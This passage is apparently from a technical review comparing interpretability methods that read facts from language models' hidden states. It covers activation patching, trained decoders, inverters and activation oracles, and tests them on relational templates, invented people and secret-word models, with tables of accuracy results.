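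| Relation | Patching, first run | Patching, rerun | Trained decoder | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country currency | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Food from country | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Player's position in sport | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Player's professional sport | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Product by company | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Star constellation | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
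| Average | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained decoder did no better on average than the plain text, and patching did much worse. Results for Ministral 8B were similar, with averages of 0.27 for patching, 0.61 for the decoder and 0.68 for plain text. Patching did better in the Llama rerun, where it beat plain text on sport and came within 5 points of it on position and constellation, but it still extracted only about half as many currencies.

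The text-only baseline has an advantage because it includes the whole passage, while patching copies the state of a single token. One source text mentions the Balearic Islands just before paella, which hints at Spain even if the model never learned where paella comes from. The baseline also has a disadvantage because chat models tend to write long replies, which may reach the 20-token limit before giving the answer.

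Li and colleagues argue that if the two methods used privileged information, they should beat the text-only baseline. That standard seems too high when the source model and the reading model are the same. The same weights supply the facts either way, so even a state that conveyed the subject perfectly could at best roughly match the text. The tie between the methods and the baseline is therefore weak evidence about whether the states contain attributes. It does show that these six relations cannot be used to detect privileged information, which is the main conclusion Li and colleagues draw from it.

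Ghandeharioun and colleagues are still right in their narrower claim that the state is enough for the model's own computation to produce the attribute. If the source and reading models are the same, any fact the upper layers supply is one the source model has learned. The gap between patching's score and the text-only score roughly shows how much is lost when a single vector replaces the passage.

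### One pair of layers

Patching needs all 32 attempts to reach an accuracy of 0.38. When Li and colleagues took the state only from layer 15 and inserted it only at the first layer, accuracy on the six relations ranged from 0.06 to 0.16. Another table in their paper gives 0.04 to 0.22 for what appears to be the same setting, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both sets average about 0.1.

One example uses a hidden state from a passage about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. With that state inserted at x, Llama continued "The official currency of x" with the dirham of the United Arab Emirates, and it continued both "The monetary unit of x" and "The national currency of x" with the peso. The inserted state was the same each time, so Llama was apparently writing some plausible currency and not looking up New Zealand's.

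These scores poorly estimate what a well-chosen pair of layers could do, because Li and colleagues did not search for the best pair. A better pair, fixed in advance, would probably score between 0.1 and 0.38.

### Rebuilding the text from the state

The reading model could match the text-only baseline by recovering the source text from the state and answering from it. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained separate models, called inverters, to reconstruct a passage from its hidden states at layer 15. They trained the inverters on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset, none from the six relations. They then gave Llama the reconstructed text and the question, without any state.

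The inverter recovered the text almost word for word when given the states of all the tokens, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two texts. The best inverter scored only 13 when given a single state. It tended to keep a sentence's structure but change the names. For example, it turned "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a phrase about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

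Even such poor reconstructions answered many of the questions. The table gives unweighted averages over the six relations for Llama.

| What Llama receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One state, inserted at each of 32 target layers in turn | 0.38 |
| One state from layer 15, inserted at the first layer | 0.10 |
| Text that a small T5 model rebuilt from one layer-15 state | 0.31 |
| Text that a Llama inverter rebuilt from one layer-15 state | 0.26 |
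| Text that a Llama inverter rebuilt from all the layer-15 states | 0.64 |
| The original text | 0.64 |

The rebuilt text did about three times as well as patching at one pair of layers, even though it too had only one source layer and one attempt. It came fairly close to patching with all 32 target layers. The result is stronger for the trained decoder, which receives every token's state. The rebuilt text matches the decoder's average, so the decoder could be only rereading the passage.

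With the T5 inverter, the rebuilt text did better than 32-layer patching on currencies (0.44 vs. 0.31) and products (0.39 vs. 0.32), but worse on athletes' sports (0.49 vs. 0.73) and positions (0.21 vs. 0.41), and far worse on constellations (0.05 vs. 0.28). Athletes and stars tend to have rare names, which an inverter easily gets wrong. A state might encode "basketball player" clearly enough for patching even if the player's name can't be recovered from it. Patching's 32 attempts may also explain part of the gap on sports, since there are few sports to guess from.

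The experiment shows that a state usually retains enough of the text to support an answer, but not that patching works by recovering the text. An inverter could also use its own weights to guess the name from an attribute in the state. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the inverters only to reproduce the exact source text.

### People who do not exist

Separating the source model's knowledge from the reading model's requires facts that only one of them has. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country, a sport, a board game, a music genre, and a favourite food and drink. They generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person and trained a copy of Llama on them. This copy was the source model, and the reading model was a Llama that had not been trained on the biographies. The source text was "My name is" followed by the person's name, and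 the target prompts were relational templates such as "The country of origin for x".

The profiles come in three versions, which differ in how a reading model could answer correctly without getting any information from the hidden state.

- In the plausible version, the profile fits the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. A reading model that recognises the name can guess both.
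- In the shuffled version, the same people have each other's profiles, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. Names no longer help, but the answers are still real countries and sports, and a common one may be right by luck.
- In the fictional version, the names and the answers are both invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The original Llama has no reason ever to write these words.

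The next table shows patching's accuracy. Two of its rows come from an extra check, in which Li and colleagues scored the answers against the profiles that the source model had not learned.

| States from a source model trained on | Scored against | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible profiles | Plausible profiles | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
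| Shuffled profiles | Plausible profiles | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Shuffled profiles | Shuffled profiles | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Plausible profiles | Shuffled profiles | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Fictional profiles | Fictional profiles | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

What the source model had learned made almost no difference to the answers. States from the model trained on shuffled profiles produced the plausible answers as often as states from the model trained on plausible ones. The two source models also scored within 2 points of each other on the shuffled answers. The reading model seems to have inferred a plausible answer from the kind of name. The trained decoder did this even more consistently. Given states from the model trained on shuffled profiles, it named the plausible country 94% of the time and the country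 that model had learned 3% of the time.

Patching scored 0.24 on shuffled sports and 0.27 on shuffled board games, against 0.03 and 0.00 for the text-only baseline, but patching had 32 attempts and the baseline had one, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues therefore sampled 32 text-only answers from Llama and counted a success if any was right. This raised the baseline to 0.19 on both attributes. It still scored zero on food and drink, where 32 guesses help less because there are many more dishes and drinks to choose from than sports. Li and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap could be due to Llama's longer replies, and with 72 people, a difference of 5 to 8 points is weak evidence of anything.

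### What a zero means

Before testing on the fictional profiles, Li and colleagues checked that the source model had learned them. When asked directly, it answered 50% to 92% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. The zeros therefore mean that the source model's knowledge did not reach the output.

We would also expect a score of zero if models look up facts late. The states came from layers 1 to 15 of 32, in a sentence that mentions no country or sport. If the trained copy recalls Veloria only in higher layers, or only once a prompt asks for a country, then the state after layer 15 identifies Gravos Brixuna at most. Getting from there to the country requires the trained copy's weights, and the reading model has the original weights. Patching would then fail even if it conveyed the state perfectly, so the result is as much evidence about where the model looks up facts as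 about whether patching reports them faithfully.

A third possibility is that the state contains "Veloria" in some form that the original Llama's upper layers cannot turn into a word the model has never written. The shuffled profiles are more informative here because the reading model can easily write "France". Its failure to do so is good evidence that the states it received did not convey the new facts in a form the original layers could use.

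Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on states from layer 15, using an extended version of the fictional test with 200 people and at most ten answers per attribute. On 40 people held out from training, the probe averaged 0.25 over the six attributes. Guessing among ten equally common answers would score 0.10, and the source model scored between 0.78 and 0.97 on every attribute except country. Either the attributes were mostly not linearly readable from the state, or the probe learned badly. It had only 160 training examples for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the fitting procedure stopped after five iterations.

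### When the reading model has the facts

In the extended version, Li and colleagues also trained the reading model on invented profiles. The table shows the model combinations they tried in the fictional tests and the patching scores.

| Source model | Reading model | What a correct answer could mean | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the profiles | Original Llama | The state conveys the attribute | 0.00 |
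| Trained on all 200 people | Trained separately on 160 of them, tested on the other 40 | The state conveys the attribute, or the reading model guessed from answers it had learned | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| Original Llama | Trained on the profiles | The reading model supplied the attribute, or guessed | 0.24 to 0.50 |
| Trained on the profiles | The same trained model | The state is enough for the model's own computation | Not tested |

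In the third row, the source model contains no information about these people, so a faithful method should score zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the reading model outputs its own knowledge. They infer from the second row that a reading model may need the same training data as the source model.

Guessing explains both rows at least as well. With ten possible answers, at least one of four independent guesses is right 34% of the time, and patching had 32 attempts. Its average was 0.35 in the second row and 0.37 in the third. In the second row, the reading model had never trained on the 40 people, so it could not have recalled their profiles, but it had learned the list of possible answers. In the third row, it had learned the profiles, but it would have scored much higher than 0.37 if the inserted states had identified the people. They probably didn't, since Morand and colleagues found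 that an unfamiliar string of tokens can rarely be recovered from a name's last token. The trained decoder, which doesn't have 32 attempts, averaged 0.24 and 0.27. Both scores are above the 0.10 expected from uniform guessing, but some answers may be more common than others, so interpreting them would require a chance score for this test.

These results still support the main point, since patching did no better when the source model had the facts than when it didn't. But they are weak evidence that a reading model with more knowledge reports that knowledge. Once the reading model has learned a short list of answers, a score above zero is no longer informative by itself.

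The most useful test missing from these experiments is in the last row of the table. Li and colleagues never patched a trained copy's state into that same copy. In the shuffled version, a researcher could patch the state for "Mohammad Aziz" from the trained copy into both that copy and the original Llama, at the same layers.

1. If the trained copy answers "France" and the original answers "Pakistan", the state identifies the person and the layers above the patch supply the country.
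2. If both answer "France", the state already contains the new fact in a form that the original layers can use.
3. If neither answers "France", the patch has failed, and nothing follows about where the fact is.

She could then raise the source layer one layer at a time. The layer at which the original Llama switches from "Pakistan" to "France" would show where the trained copy had finished its lookup. This would measure the difference between a hidden state that identifies a subject and one that contains an attribute much more directly than a test on capitals, where both models have the same facts.

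### Different model families

The question of whose knowledge an answer reports is unavoidable when the source and reading models come from different families. Li and colleagues inserted Llama's states into Ministral through a trained mapping function. At the single pair of layers, patching averaged 0.08, compared with 0.12 for Llama reading its own states. Both averages are too low for the comparison to show much. The trained decoder's average fell from 0.64 to 0.08, even though Li and colleagues trained a new decoder on Llama's states.

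In one failure that Li and colleagues chose as an example, the source text was about the iPhone 4s and its operating system, iOS, and the template was meant to produce the name of the company that had developed it. Llama continued with text about an iOS update for iPhones and iPads. Ministral gave a short history of NCR, a maker of cash registers. The facts about NCR must have come from Ministral's weights, and nothing in the output showed that Ministral had lost the subject. Li and colleagues say their training may have been inadequate, so they do not claim that reading across model families is impossible.

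### Decoders that recover facts from a trained copy

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reply to this criticism with a better-trained decoder. An activation oracle is a language model that learns to answer questions about another model's states. Its prompt has a placeholder for each state, and the researcher adds the state to the placeholder's own state in one of the first layers:

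$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the placeholder's ordinary state and $v_i$ is the state under inspection. The formula keeps only the direction of $v_i$ and rescales it to the length of $h_i$. Patching would replace $h_i$ instead, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this made the vectors grow excessively during training.

Each oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions a chatbot has received, some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, and in the rest the oracle predicts the words before or after the inserted states. None of the training states came from models with newly learned facts.

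A rebuilt version of the test used 100 shuffled profiles of invented people, and copies of several models were trained on them. The oracle came from the original model, so it could not have learned these profiles. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all three kinds of training example. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training examples made no clear difference to its accuracy.

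A score of 14% is low but probably better than guessing. Karvonen and colleagues say that often only three to five of the 100 people share an answer, so a fixed guess would usually be right about 3 to 5% of the time. Some of the new facts therefore seem to be present in the states at half the network's depth, in a form that a trained decoder can use. Running the same oracle on states from the original model would be a useful further control. If the oracle still scored near 14%, it would only be guessing better than an untrained model does.

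The oracles had advantages over patching, including receiving the states of every token in "My name is" and the name, instead of just one, and having learned what inserted states look like. Even so, a perfect score may be impossible for any decoder, because the trained copies may hold the facts in a form tied to one kind of question. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the profiles but did little better than chance when the same facts appeared as yes-or-no questions.

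### Secret words

The oracles did better at facts that the source model was using. In one test, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspects internal states. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles also matched or beat the best prompt-only baselines.

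The source text never contains the secret word, so a success cannot come from rereading it. The results may differ from those for the invented people because of what the source model has to compute. The model needs the secret word to choose a hint, but it does not need to recall Mohammad Aziz's favourite board game when it reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz". If recall depends on the prompt in this way, a failure on the invented people is partly a result of the source sentence. A researcher could test this by taking the state from a sentence such as "Mohammad Aziz is looking forward to playing his favourite board game".

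An oracle's accuracy depends heavily on which layer the states come from and on the answer format. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words and found accuracies from 17% to 65%. For one model with 27 billion weights, accuracy was 6% with states from halfway up the network and 41% with states from three quarters of the way up, which is a reason to distrust conclusions based on layer 15 alone. When they scored each of the 20 possible words instead of letting the oracle write freely, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled for at least one. Information can therefore be available from a state even when it doesn't appear in the generated text. Scoring candidate answers would also suit relational templates, since a researcher could compare the scores of "Paris" and "Madrid" at one pair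 of layers without searching 20 tokens from every target layer.

The oracles give little warning when they are wrong. In one example from Torrielli and colleagues, an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. They found that the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed was a much better guide to whether an answer was correct, and that the oracle's stated numerical confidence was useless on all four models.

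### Patching on general questions

Patching looks almost worthless in a newer comparison. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state of the last token in each short text and asked each method one general and one detailed question about the text. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | States from Llama 3.1 8B | States from Mistral Small 24B |
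|---|---|---|
| Patching, adapted to direct questions | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.475 | 0.516 |

This does not test attribute extraction. One of the texts is about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, and the detailed question asks for the event's number in its series. The text ends with the host's name, and there is no particular reason to expect the state there to represent "54th". In a relational template, the state comes from the subject's own name and the question is about that subject.

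Zhao and colleagues also changed the method. They inserted the state at one low layer and asked the question directly, which they describe as an adaptation that does not exactly reproduce the original prompt. They therefore tested patching without its original wording or its many attempts. The other two methods had been trained on more than 300,000 questions and answers about texts from the same sources as the test. The scores show that an untrained model reads a whole passage poorly from one vector in this setup, but they don't measure how often it would find a country's currency.

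A serious weakness of the trained decoders is that they invent details to fill gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested them on 250 one-sentence summaries of fictitious patients' notes. When asked for the patient's name, the activation oracle made one up 99% of the time and gave the right one 1% of the time. The LatentQA decoder made one up 90% of the time and gave the right one 9% of the time. For a Ms. Montgomery with irregular periods and hot flashes, it answered "Ms. Smith". As with Llama's peso for New Zealand, the reading model produced the kind of answer the question required, but not the correct one.

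Zhao and colleagues try to limit this by separating the two steps. Their method first rebuilds the source text from the state, without seeing any question, and a second model then answers from the rebuilt text alone. The method invented names for 10% of the patients, and its best version scored 0.624 on Llama's states in the main comparison. A researcher can read the rebuilt text to see what the answer is based on. But training rewards the method for reproducing the names and numbers in the source text and penalises any others, so a fact that the source model correctly recalled would count as an error if the text didn't mention it.
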